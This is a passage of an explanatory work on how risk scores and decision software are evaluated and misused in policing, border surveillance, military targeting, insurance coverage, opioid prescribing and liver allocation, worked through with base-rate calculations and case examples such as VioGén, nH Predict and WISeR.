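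A trial that ended after the first few cases would show a 6-point gain but not the later decline. A longer trial could be just as misleading if the same doctor had the software in some cases and not in others. If occasional use changed the doctor's habits as much as constant use, the trial would compare 82% with 76% and again show a 6-point gain. This would be three times the true benefit, because the doctor would have become worse at working alone.

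The Wisconsin trial alternated cases in this way. Imai and colleagues tested whether seeing the score in one case affected the judge's later decisions and found no evidence that it did, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect an effect. The child protection trial also randomised families instead of workers. It could overstate the software's benefit if workers got out of practice at searching records themselves, or understate it if they learned from the software what to look for and applied this to every family.

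Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomising the professionals. Some would always have the software, some would never have it, and others would gain or lose it at different times. Comparing new users with long-standing ones would reveal habituation, and comparing people who had just lost the software with those who never had it would reveal any loss of skill. This design needs many participants, so a court with one judge couldn't use it. It also depends on the software staying the same throughout the trial.

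Without such a trial, the evidence on loss of skill is hard to interpret. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopy at Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths. After the AI was introduced, doctors working without it found growths in a smaller share of patients than before. Loss of skill would produce this result, but the researchers compared two periods and did not randomise doctors or patients. Critics have suggested other explanations, such as a heavier workload in the later period or differences between the patients. Randomly withdrawing the software from some regular users would help to separate these explanations, because the doctors who lost it and those who never had it would be working in the same period.

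## Police, border and military systems in use

Spanish police use software called VioGén to score the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. A randomised trial like the one in child protection would be hard to run on it, because legal, ethical and social reasons rule out a control group, according to research cited in Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). The evidence on VioGén comes instead from police rules, official statistics and reviews of women's deaths, all of which are easy to misread.

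### How VioGén sets protection

VioGén has been in use since 2007 everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own systems. When a woman reports violence, an officer answers 35 questions about her case, such as whether the man used a weapon and whether she has said she wants to leave him. Under the current order, the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), the officer, never the woman, must complete the form and should compare her account with those of witnesses and relatives.

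Each risk factor present adds points, and the total determines the level. The table shows the points from an earlier version of the form and the reassessment intervals used before a 2025 overhaul. Both come from Eticas, and the case numbers come from the interior ministry's *Datos estadísticos* (2026).

| Level | Points (earlier version) | Reassessment (before overhaul) | Active cases, May 2026 |
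|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 0 to 9.4 | – | Level abolished |
| Low | 9.4 to 21.9 | Every 60 days | 87,005 |
| Medium | 21.9 to 34.7 | Every 30 days | 14,736 |
| High | 34.7 to 45.3 | Within 7 days | 1,168 |
| Extreme | Above 45.3 | Within 72 hours | 28 |

Police protect a woman at extreme risk around the clock. At the higher risk levels, they patrol past the woman's home and monitor the man's movements. At the lower levels, support is mainly follow-up calls.

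The developers chose the thresholds partly to fit the resources available. According to Eticas, they also wanted few dangerous cases in the lowest level and most of the serious ones above medium. A "low risk" rating therefore reflects available resources as well as danger. If Spain had had twice as many officers for this work, the developers could have set lower thresholds, and some women rated low risk would have been rated medium for the same level of danger.

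A risk factor the officer doesn't know about adds no points to the score. Luz, a woman from a village in southern Spain, told The New York Times in 2024 that police repeatedly rated her low risk because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell them everything. Some of the officers knew her personally. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her risk level rose to extreme.

The ministry's order says that the officer makes the final decision, but officers can only raise the risk level VioGén assigns, not lower it. The order also says that VioGén doesn't use machine learning and that its thresholds don't change as it runs, so an officer could in principle learn what the software tends to miss without worrying that its behavior will change.

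The score also goes to the court, in a report that lists the officer's answers. In 2016, VioGén rated Stefany González Escarraman's risk as negligible after her husband punched and choked her. A judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score and the husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later, he stabbed her to death. In 2020, her family won a verdict against the state for failing to assess the risk adequately and protect her.

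In that case the court was a poor check on the police assessment because the judge used the same score. A judge who adds the score to the facts in the police file also counts the same evidence twice. Maria del Carmen Gutiérrez, who sits in Malaga's gender violence court, told the BBC that VioGén is only one of the things she considers. She said she sometimes grants orders to women with low scores and refuses them to women with high ones (*Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, BBC, 2025).

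### Deaths among women rated low risk

Lobna Hemid went to the police near Madrid in January 2022 after her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. The New York Times examined judicial reports on 98 women whose partners or former partners killed them after a VioGén assessment, and found that VioGén had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk.

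That figure sounds damning, but a score can be right and still produce it. Suppose police assess 100,000 women. The software places 80,000 in a low group, where the true risk of being killed is 0.05%, and 20,000 in a high group, where it is 0.2%:

Deaths in the low group = 80,000 × 0.0005 = 40

Deaths in the high group = 20,000 × 0.002 = 40

Half of the deaths occur in the low-risk group, even though the software's risk estimates are correct for every group and women in the high-risk group are four times as likely to die. If extra protection prevents half of the deaths that would otherwise occur, police save one life for every 1,000 women they protect in the high-risk group and one for every 4,000 in the low-risk group. If there are too few officers to protect everyone, police should still start with the high-risk group.

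The real figures suggest that VioGén separates women by risk. Between 2015 and 2021, 87% to 94% of active cases were at the two lowest levels. If the share was 90% for the period of the judicial reports, then 90% of women accounted for 56% of the deaths and the other 10% for 44%. A woman at medium risk or above would have been about seven times as likely to be killed as a woman at a lower level. This estimate is rough because it compares deaths over many years with the cases open at particular moments. Protection may also have prevented deaths at the higher levels, which would mean the real difference in danger was larger.

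This does not show that VioGén found every case it could have. Suppose that 8,000 of the 80,000 women in the low group have neighbours who have heard serious threats, and that these women's true risk is 0.3%. They would account for 24 of the group's 40 deaths. The score would still look well calibrated because the group's average risk would be 0.05%, but these 8,000 women would be in more danger than those in the high group, and police could find them by asking the neighbours.

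The officer who assessed Hemid may have had too little information to enter, in which case a better formula wouldn't have helped much. Her neighbours and staff at her children's school told The New York Times that police never interviewed them, and the staff said they had seen signs of trouble. According to a police report, Hemid was tired and wanted to finish the interview and go home. One police union said that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims.

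The interior ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that a different partner committed others. Both are reasonable grounds for not counting every death as a failed prediction. But the ministry refused to disclose the scores of all 247 women killed after an assessment since 2007. To judge the software, outsiders would need the number of women assessed at each level and the number killed within a fixed period, such as six months. The ministry could publish those totals without identifying anybody.

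Repeat violence is a better test than murder because it is far more common. According to the ministry, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported being harmed again. The levels are in the right order, but "negligible" was a poor name for a risk of about one in twelve, especially as some women would not have reported a second attack.

The ministry's main evidence that VioGén works is a fall in repeat attacks from 40% of cases to 15% since 2007. The software may well have contributed, since it gave police a routine for following up every case, but the comparison can't separate the software's effect from that of new laws, specialised courts or changes in who reports. If more women now go to the police after a first threat, the share who are attacked again will fall even if protection hasn't improved.

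### Do police rely too much on the score?

Officers accept VioGén's risk level about 95% of the time. Spanish officials gave The New York Times this figure, and Eticas traces it to a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. Police have changed the questionnaire several times since then. Eticas concludes that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation and are delegating their judgement to it.

The rate alone is weak evidence for that, partly because officers can't lower a score. Suppose they agree with the software in 80% of cases, think the level too high in 15% and too low in 5%. The records will show 95% acceptance, although officers disagreed with one score in five. (This applies to the 2014 figure only if the ban on lowering scores was already in force.)

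Overriding 5% of scores could also considerably change how many women receive the higher levels of protection. In May 2026, 15,932 of the 102,937 active cases were at medium risk or above. If officers had raised 5% of all active cases from low to medium, those 5,147 cases would account for nearly a third of the cases at medium risk or above.

To show overreliance, researchers would need to know which scores were wrong given the evidence available at the time. If scores are too low for 60 of 1,000 women and officers raise 50 scores, the acceptance rate is 95% whether they corrected 45 of the errors or only five.

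The records would therefore have to include the risk level the software calculated, the level the officer chose and the reasons for any change. Experienced assessors could then rate a random sample of the files without seeing either level. Checking only what happened to the women afterwards would be misleading, because a correct warning can look wrong when protection prevents the harm.

Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences decisions, suggests that people state their own decision before they see the software's. Police could test this at randomly chosen stations and record how often officers change their minds after seeing the score. If an officer who first judged a woman to be at high risk accepted a low score without new evidence, that would be much better evidence of deference than the 95% figure. The experiment would need a safeguard so that no woman loses protection,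 such as always using the higher of the two risk levels.

Practice may vary between police forces and provinces. In official statistics for May 2026, 22% of active cases handled by the Civil Guard, which mainly polices rural areas, were at medium risk or above, compared with 12% for the National Police. The share was 31% in the province of Castellón and 7% in Albacete. The violence in these places may differ, and so may the rules of thumb that officers use to question women, raise scores or close cases. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that nobody has systematically studied how police and courts use VioGén.

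Eticas tried to examine the system from outside because the ministry had not taken up its 2018 offer of a free, confidential audit. It interviewed women whose cases had gone through VioGén and analysed public records of killings. According to the BBC, Eticas found that 71 women killed between 2003 and 2021 had previously reported abuse, and that those with VioGén records had been rated at negligible or medium risk. The ministry's figure is 247, so the public records evidently cover only some of the deaths.

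Juan José López-Ossorio, who helped create VioGén and heads research on gender violence at the ministry, dismissed the audit because Eticas had no access to VioGén's data. The lack of access does limit what the audit can show about the software's accuracy, but the ministry controls the data. Eticas also notes that most published studies of VioGén come from people who helped develop it or have ties to the ministry or police. López-Ossorio also fears that an outside audit could endanger the women whose cases are on file. This risk is a reason to control access carefully, and hospitals manage similar risks when they share patients' records with researchers.

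### Results since the 2025 overhaul

The ministry announced a new version, VioGén 2, in January 2025, and the new rules took effect on 30 June. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that officials described the changes as long planned. Police must now enter more information, and the system no longer has a "negligible" risk level. In its order, the ministry concedes that the name "negligible" fitted badly with cases in which women later suffered serious attacks.

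Dropping that level has changed the labels more than how protection is distributed. In November 2024, about 85% of active cases were classed as little risk. In May 2026, when police had reassessed 98% of active cases under the new rules, 84.5% were classed as low risk. However, the new low level distinguishes between women with and without a court order in force, which may affect how police manage their cases.

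A change in the timing of reassessments could matter more. Lina, a woman in the seaside town of Benalmádena, reported her former partner in January 2025. VioGén rated her at medium risk, and a court refused her a restraining order. She died in a fire at her home three weeks later, and police arrested the former partner. Under the old rules, police had 30 days to reassess her. The new rules require the first reassessment within 15 days for women at medium risk or above. One would therefore have been due before she died, though nobody can know whether it would have changed her risk level.

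The new system also continues to flag cases that could turn lethal. It attaches a notice to the police report recommending that the court seek a further expert assessment. In May 2026 this flag applied to 12,711 active cases, or 80% of all those at medium risk or above. The flag is so common among these cases that it adds little to what a judge already knows from the risk level.

Lethal violence is also too rare for the flag to be right often. Antena 3's *La violencia machista deja 51 mujeres asesinadas en España* (2026) counts 51 women killed by partners or former partners by early December 2026, 15 of whom had reported the man. Even if all 15 cases had been flagged, that would be about one death for every 850 flagged cases open in May. The flag could still be worth having if an expert assessment costs little and sometimes leads to better protection.

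The number of killings can't yet show whether the overhaul worked. The Spanish equality ministry's *Principales datos Diciembre 2025* gives 48 for 2025, and the total for 2024 was 49. Chance alone typically moves a yearly count of about 50 up or down by seven. Most of the women killed had never reported the man who killed them, so better scoring could have done little for them.

The women who had reported are a more relevant group, but a small one. OKDIARIO's *La mujer asesinada en Jaén figuraba con riesgo bajo* (2026) gives an early count for 2025 in which 10 of 46 cases had an earlier complaint, seven of them made by the victim. If the number rose to 15 in 2026, the increase could still be due to chance. The article also reports that a woman killed in Quesada in January 2026 had been rated at low risk by VioGén. Her death shows that women rated at low risk are still sometimes killed, as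 some would be even if the score were well calibrated.

Whether a woman has made a complaint also doesn't show whether she has a risk score. EFE's *Se elevan a 50 los feminicidios en 2026 tras la semana negra* (2026) reports that Gloria Vallejo had an active VioGén file linked to the man arrested over her death, although she had never made a complaint against him. A proper evaluation would need to include every woman with a file and her risk level on the date of any later attack.

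### The Basque risk scale

Police in the Basque Country use a different checklist, the EPV, which has 20 questions. *Judging the algorithm* (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2022) found that the EPV classed more than half of high-risk cases as low risk. This criticism is more serious than the one based on the 55 deaths in Spain's judicial reports, because of how the EPV's developers tested it.

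The EPV's developers studied 1,081 men whom women had reported to the police. Officers sorted them into 269 who had committed severe violence, including attempted murder, and 812 whose violence was less severe. The developers then looked for the questions that best separated the two groups. This test only required the EPV to recognise violence that police had already judged to be severe, so the rarity of murder can't explain why it missed half of those cases. The test also can't show how well the EPV predicts new attacks.

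One case in the study is an example of a good override. A woman whom the researchers call María reported her former husband in 2018, and the EPV rated the risk as low. He had made no death threats, but he was stalking her and her daughter, walking around near their home and ringing the entryphone. The EPV had no question that covered this. The judge read the full report and concluded that the risk was high.

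Valdivia and colleagues report that some judges have to decide on protective measures within an hour, and that judges have no clear guidelines on how much weight to give the score. Julián García Marcos, one of the three researchers, is a judge in the Basque courts.

Telecinco's *Biansi, la mujer asesinada en Bilbao delante de sus hijos, compartía vivienda* (2026) reports that Basque police had rated a woman at the lowest of their four risk levels before she was stabbed in November 2026. She was sharing a flat with her former partner, despite a court order for him to stay away from her. It is unclear when police last assessed her. If they did so before he moved back in, the score may have been reasonable at the time but badly out of date when he attacked her. In that case, the remedy would be quicker reassessment, and a more accurate questionnaire would have made little difference.

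### Face searches and photo line-ups

A wrong VioGén score can leave a woman without protection, and a wrong face match can put an innocent person in jail. Officers in the Western Australian trial could compare a passer-by with the watchlist photograph on the spot. But an investigator who searches a database after a crime has only an image of the culprit, and the search may return a photograph of someone who lives hundreds of miles away.

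Suppose a face recognition search has a one in a million chance of returning any given innocent person in the database because they look like the culprit. A search of 100,000 people will usually return no innocent lookalikes, but a search of 10 million will return about ten. If the culprit isn't in the database, everyone the search returns is innocent. Adding photographs makes the culprit more likely to be in the database, but it also adds more innocent people who resemble him.

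Investigators often try to confirm a face recognition match by showing a witness a photo line-up, usually the suspect's picture among five others. This can be useful when police suspect someone for a reason unrelated to appearance, such as a fingerprint, because an innocent suspect then has no particular reason to look like the culprit. But a face search picks out people who look like the culprit, so a witness may identify an innocent suspect because of that same resemblance.

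Suppose other evidence gives a suspect a 20% chance of being guilty, or odds of 1 to 4. A witness would pick the real culprit 70% of the time. If the suspect is innocent and police found him through a fingerprint, the witness picks somebody half the time, and one in six of those picks is the suspect, so he is picked about 8% of the time. If he is an innocent lookalike found through a face search, the witness picks him 50% of the time.

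| How police found the suspect | Witness picks him if guilty | Witness picks him if innocent | Chance of guilt after the witness picks him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | 70% | 8% | 68% |
| Face search | 70% | 50% | 26% |

The witness may be equally confident in both cases. A detective who treats the identification as independent evidence is counting the same evidence twice, like a doctor who counts a patient's fever twice.

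The identification is even weaker evidence if the witness never saw the crime. In the Detroit case that later led to a settlement, a security worker who had only watched the shop's video picked Robert Williams from a photo line-up. She was comparing his photograph with the same footage the software had used. In the face-matching experiments, people who saw a "same person" label needed less similarity to call two faces a match, which suggests a further problem.

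Police can better check a facial recognition match with evidence that doesn't depend on appearance, such as work records, phone data or bank transactions that show where the suspect was at the time. This matters most in searches of large databases, which often return people with no known connection to the place where the crime happened.

Civil liberties groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union count known wrongful arrests linked to face recognition, but these counts can't give an error rate without the total number of arrests made after face matches. Twenty known cases would be 2% of 1,000 such arrests but 0.02% of 100,000. The true number of wrongful arrests is also likely to be higher, because some suspects never learn that police used a face search, and an innocent person may accept a plea deal to get out of jail. If only one wrongful arrest in ten became public, both percentages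 would be ten times as high.

Known cases are still good evidence of how errors happen. They can show that police skipped an alibi check or relied on a tainted line-up, and a police force can fix those failures without knowing how common they are. To estimate the error rate, police would have to record every search, every arrest that followed and the outcome of each case.

### Number plates at the US border

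In November 2025 the Associated Press reported that the US Border Patrol was monitoring drivers across the country with cameras that read number plates. Software flags vehicles whose routes look suspicious, and federal agents may pass the information to local police. Officers then stop the driver, often citing something minor such as speeding, tinted windows or an air freshener that blocks the view.

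Smugglers are rare among drivers, as wanted people are in a crowd, so most of the software's flags could be wrong. If one car in 10,000 is carrying smuggled goods or people, a million cars would include 100 smugglers. If the software flags 80 of them and 1% of everyone else, it flags about 10,000 innocent drivers, and fewer than one flag in 100 is right.

Mistaken flags are hard to count when police stop the flagged driver for a minor traffic offence. If the officer finds nothing and records only a warning for speeding, the driver and the courts may never learn that software prompted the stop. The agency could measure how often its flags are correct only if it recorded every flag and every search that found nothing.

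404 Media reported in September 2026 that the Border Patrol had also used bank records. A second source of data could reduce false alarms considerably if it were independent of the first. In the example above, suppose a check of bank records also picked out 80% of smugglers and 1% of other drivers. Of the cars flagged by both checks, 64 would belong to smugglers and about 100 to innocent people, so nearly two in five flags would be correct. The improvement would be much smaller if the same innocent habits triggered both checks. Someone who regularly visits relatives near the border, for example, may have both an unusual route and unusual payments. The extra check would also expose many people's finances to the government, a drawback that the success rate does not measure.

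### Military target lists

The best-known account of software that helps select people for attack is an April 2024 report by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news outlet, about a system called Lavender. The report relies mainly on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, who said that the army used Lavender in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that at one stage the system had marked as many as 37,000 people.

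According to these sources, the army approved the system's use after staff checked a sample and found the system was right about 90% of the time. Officers then spent as little as 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts examined each target independently. In both accounts, the army had software that brought together intelligence on suspected militants, but they differ on whether its output largely determined who was attacked.

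If the anonymous sources are right, the check could have caught very few errors. At an error rate of 10%, the software would have wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people. Confirming that a target is a man would remove only the women among them. It could not distinguish a militant from a civilian man with a similar name or pattern of phone calls. Doing so would take evidence the software had not already used.

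The 10% figure is uncertain. Staff presumably judged the sample against other intelligence, which could also be wrong, and a sample checked at the start can't show whether accuracy changed as the war went on. The figure also doesn't measure the harm to other people. The sources said the army was at times willing to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant, so even a strike on a correctly identified target could kill many civilians. The army said it assessed each strike individually and did not carry out strikes when it expected excessive harm to civilians.

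Outsiders can't settle the dispute from the published accounts. Records of what evidence analysts consulted, how long each review took and how often they rejected the software's recommendations would help. A high approval rate wouldn't prove that analysts had deferred to the software, any more than it does for Spanish police. But if analysts had approved thousands of recommendations in under 20 seconds each, without consulting other evidence, it would be hard to maintain that they had examined each target independently.

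## Systems that allocate care, drugs and organs

An insurer or a transplant service can delegate thousands of decisions at once by choosing what its software predicts and what happens at each score. A doctor who knows the patient may disagree with the result, but often she can only appeal it.

### Cost as a substitute for need

Many American hospitals and insurers offer extra help, such as a dedicated nurse, to people with complex illnesses. Places are limited, so software helps them choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used commercial tool that predicted how much each patient's care would cost. At the hospital they examined, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors could consider others with lower scores.

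A patient's medical costs depend on how sick she is, but also on whether she can get care. Suppose two patients have the same four chronic conditions, but one sees doctors half as often because she can't take time off work. Software that ranks patients by predicted cost will rate her as less needy, even if its predictions are perfect. Black patients were more often in her position, so at any given score they were considerably sicker than white patients. Checking the tool's calibration against actual costs would not have revealed this, because its predictions were about right for both groups.

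Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified automatically. When the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the cutoff, the Black share rose to 46.5%. In new models the researchers trained, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group with cost as the target and 26.7% with the number of chronic conditions, so a better target would close only part of the gap. Doctors' own choices about whom to enrol also corrected little of it.

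Optum, which sold the tool, said the cost score was only one of many things hospitals should consider, along with the doctor's knowledge of the patient. The researchers also worked with the developer on a version that combined predicted health with predicted cost. It reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84%. In 2024 the US government issued a civil rights rule requiring hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in their decision tools. The rule doesn't require them to publish what their scores predict, so outsiders can't easily tell how many still select patients by cost.

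### How long an insurer pays for rehabilitation

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered him through Medicare Advantage, the private plans that the US government funds as an alternative to its own insurance for older people. The company paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died.

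The family's lawsuit against UnitedHealth, filed in November 2023, concerns nH Predict, software from its subsidiary naviHealth. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, the software compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care that patient should need. Even an accurate average would be too short for many patients. If the database records how long earlier patients stayed, it also reflects what their insurers were willing to pay for, which may be less than the patients needed.

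UnitedHealth has said that nH Predict helps staff and families plan care but doesn't make coverage decisions, which it says follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. But HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected number of days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day projection, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each employee's average, an employee who extended one patient's stay would have to shorten others to meet it. Such a target gives staff a strong reason to follow the prediction, even if the tool doesn't officially decide coverage.

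In February 2025 a federal judge let the families' breach-of-contract claims proceed. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over information about how it built nH Predict and whether it designed the tool to replace doctors. By late October 2026 the court had not certified a class of patients or ruled on whether the denials were lawful.

*Refusal of Recovery*, an October 2024 report by a US Senate subcommittee, found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. The timing suggests that automation may have contributed, but many insurers relaxed their approval rules early in the pandemic, so the 2020 rate may have been unusually low. Denial rates also don't show which patients needed the care.

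### What appeals prove

Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI* reported that the families suing the insurer claim nH Predict has a "90% error rate". That figure is the share of appeals that succeeded, and the families say only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals, of which 18 would succeed, and nobody would check the other 9,980 denials.

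Both figures can be true because people who appeal are not typical of everyone who is denied. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 denials were wrong. If the few who appealed mostly had clear cases and a doctor willing to argue for them, 90% of them could win even though the overall error rate was 30%. The true error rate could also be as high as 90%, since many patients with good cases may be too ill to appeal, or unable to pay for care while they wait for an answer.

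An appeal can succeed even when the first decision was reasonable. The doctor may have added a missing test result, or the insurer may have given in to avoid the cost of a dispute.

Medicare Advantage insurers together denied 3.2 million of nearly 50 million requests in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. If every successful appeal corrected an error, at least about 10% of all denials were wrong. The true error rate could be almost 98%, because any of the 2.8 million denials that nobody appealed could also have been wrong. This is the same selective labels problem that arises with releases from jail, since outcomes are known only for the denials that patients appealed. An independent panel could narrow the range by reviewing a random sample of the unappealed denials.

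When only 0.2% of denials are appealed, an insurer has little financial reason to correct its software, even if 90% of those appeals succeed. It still keeps 99.8% of what it saves by denying care, if the claims are of similar value. Even at the national appeal and success rates, it keeps about 90%.

### Rules that require a clinician

Federal rules let Medicare Advantage insurers use software in coverage decisions, but the insurer must consider the individual patient's circumstances, and a physician or other qualified professional must review any denial made on medical grounds. California law has gone further since January 2025, forbidding AI to deny care as medically unnecessary and reserving that decision for a licensed clinician.

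Such rules are weak if the clinician has no time to think. In a separate lawsuit, patients allege that Cigna's PxDx system let the insurer's doctors reject claims in batches, at about one a second. A doctor who signs that quickly could satisfy a rule that requires only a signature. Cigna has said that PxDx uses no AI and doesn't stop anyone getting care, because it checks bills for common procedures after treatment. A patient may still receive the bill, however. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked a California court on 30 October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million people.

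### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, the government's own insurance, seldom required doctors to get approval before treating patients. In January 2026 it began a six-year pilot in six states called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* reports that six companies, one in each state, use AI to check whether requests meet Medicare's existing coverage rules. This is a narrower task than forecasting a patient's recovery. The pilot covers 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds.

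Only a licensed clinician can recommend that Medicare refuse payment. A doctor can treat a patient without asking for approval first, but the company that would have handled the request then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

According to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry they’ll lose out on care* (2026), the companies reviewing claims receive a share of the savings from denials and face penalties for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates. Penalties that depend on appeals would have to be large to deter wrong denials. Suppose a company earns $100 for each claim it denies, and nothing if the patient wins an appeal. If patients successfully appeal one wrong denial in ten, ten wrong denials earn the company $900, so the penalty for each successful appeal must exceed $900 to make them unprofitable. Medicare could use smaller penalties if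 it also audited denials that patients don't appeal.

The first results cover January to June 2026. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the change in visits in the pilot states with the change in other states. Relative to the other states, visits for the steroid injections fell by 15.0% and visits for the other services by 19.5%. The combined fall was about 16%, close to the figure for injections because they are much more common. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* adds that use of services outside the pilot did not change significantly, which makes it likely that the new reviews caused the fall.

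It is not yet known whether patients lost useful care, which Neprash called "the key question". Savings are also hard to estimate from visit counts, since skin substitutes made up 83% of spending on the covered services in 2024. Some patients may switch to more expensive treatment. Mary Langley, a 70-year-old in Oklahoma who had been managing her arthritis with joint injections, told HPPR that she was having a shoulder replacement earlier than expected. She was worried about how the pilot would affect her care.

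HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports that Texas officials estimated that 62% of requests were approved at the first attempt. Cohere Health, the company that runs the reviews there, says it uses its technology only to automate approvals and never to deny care. Both can be true if the software approves the easy requests and clinicians refuse or query the rest. But those clinicians would then see only requests the software had not approved, and might treat the lack of automatic approval as evidence against the patient.

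The clearest harm so far is delay. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer, spent ten hours on the road for one injection because his clinic needed an extra visit to get approval. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* reports that Medicare ordered Virtix Health, which runs the pilot in Washington state, to correct its slow reviews. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued and obtained records showing that at least four of the six companies in the pilot received requests for information or for corrective plans in the first three months.

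Abe Sutton, the official in charge, said the pilot "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care". More than 60 members of Congress have asked Medicare to end the pilot by 31 December 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, concluded in May that Medicare should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it, according to Fu's *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*.

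### Opioid risk scores

In the United States, a doctor or pharmacist deciding whether to supply an opioid painkiller may first see a score from NarxCare, software sold by Bamboo Health. NarxCare uses state databases in which pharmacies record every controlled drug they dispense. It produces separate scores for opioids, sedatives and stimulants, and another for the overall risk of a fatal overdose. An article quoted by Drug War Facts says that clinicians may see these scores beside a patient's height, weight and allergies. It criticises the sale of such tools without rigorous outside validation.

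The overdose risk score is officially advisory, and NarxCare's *Explain the Overdose Risk Score* tells clinicians never to use its reports as the sole justification for providing or refusing a drug. But police can obtain records from the prescription database, under conditions that vary by state. A doctor who prescribes despite a high score therefore leaves a record that an investigator might question, while the harm from refusing a patient in pain is much less visible.

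The main supporting evidence is an independent study, *Validation and Threshold Identification of a Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Clinical Opioid Risk Metric* (Cochran, Brown and colleagues, 2021). It compared the opioid score with patients' answers to a World Health Organization questionnaire about substance use. Bamboo Health's *Peer-Reviewed Study Validates NarxCare as Effective Patient Screening Solution for Opioid Risk* cites the study's conclusion that the score works as an initial screener. That would justify asking a high-scoring patient more questions. Because the study took its measurements at a single point in time, it can't show whether the score predicts overdoses, or whether patients do better when doctors use it.

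A rival score from Epic, the developer of the sepsis model, shows how hard it is to predict overdoses. Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’* reports that in a large study, the score had flagged as high risk only 185 of the 2,362 patients who overdosed or were diagnosed with opioid addiction. For each patient it flagged correctly, it flagged about 13 who had neither outcome within a year.

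The evidence that doctors have turned patients away because of NarxCare comes mostly from individual accounts. In 2021 WIRED described a woman with endometriosis, a painful condition of the womb lining, whose doctor dropped her after seeing her NarxCare report. Her record included drugs that vets had prescribed for her dogs. Lynn Webster, a pain specialist, told Pain News Network that overestimated risk may lead doctors to cut patients' doses or abandon them, which could increase the risk of overdose. If so, a high score could help cause the overdoses it is meant to predict.

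### Which patient gets a liver

The UK has too few donor livers, so every offer to one patient is a refusal to others. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, introduced in 2018, uses a Transplant Benefit Score to rank adults across the country for each liver. The score is a difference between two predictions:

Benefit = expected survival over five years with this liver − expected survival over five years without it

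The patient with the highest score gets the offer. That patient's doctors can decline a liver they think unsuitable, but they can't redirect it to someone they consider more deserving. The British Liver Trust explains that the scheme covers livers from donors who died of a brain injury, which make up about half of the total. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped go to the nearest transplant centre, where doctors choose the recipient. Children and people with sudden liver failure are on separate lists.

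The designers could instead have put the sickest patients first (need) or those likely to live longest after a transplant (utility). Three invented patients show how much the goal matters:

| | Age 55 | Age 62 | Age 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years alive in the next five without a transplant | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Years alive in the next five with a transplant | 3.0 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Five-year benefit | 2.5 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
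| Lifetime benefit, in years | 7 | 10 | 30 |

The 55-year-old would rank first under a scheme based on need, and the 28-year-old under one based on utility. The 62-year-old would rank first under the UK's score, but if that score counted benefit over a whole lifetime, the 28-year-old would rank first by a wide margin.

The last row is central to the dispute over younger patients. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) argues that the five-year limit underestimates how much younger patients gain from a transplant. The charity represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors typically diagnose in patients' twenties or thirties. The designers chose five years because they lacked longer records, and more data now exist. But a 30-year forecast would depend on data from patients who had their transplants decades ago, when treatment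 was different, and a lifetime measure would move many older patients down the list.

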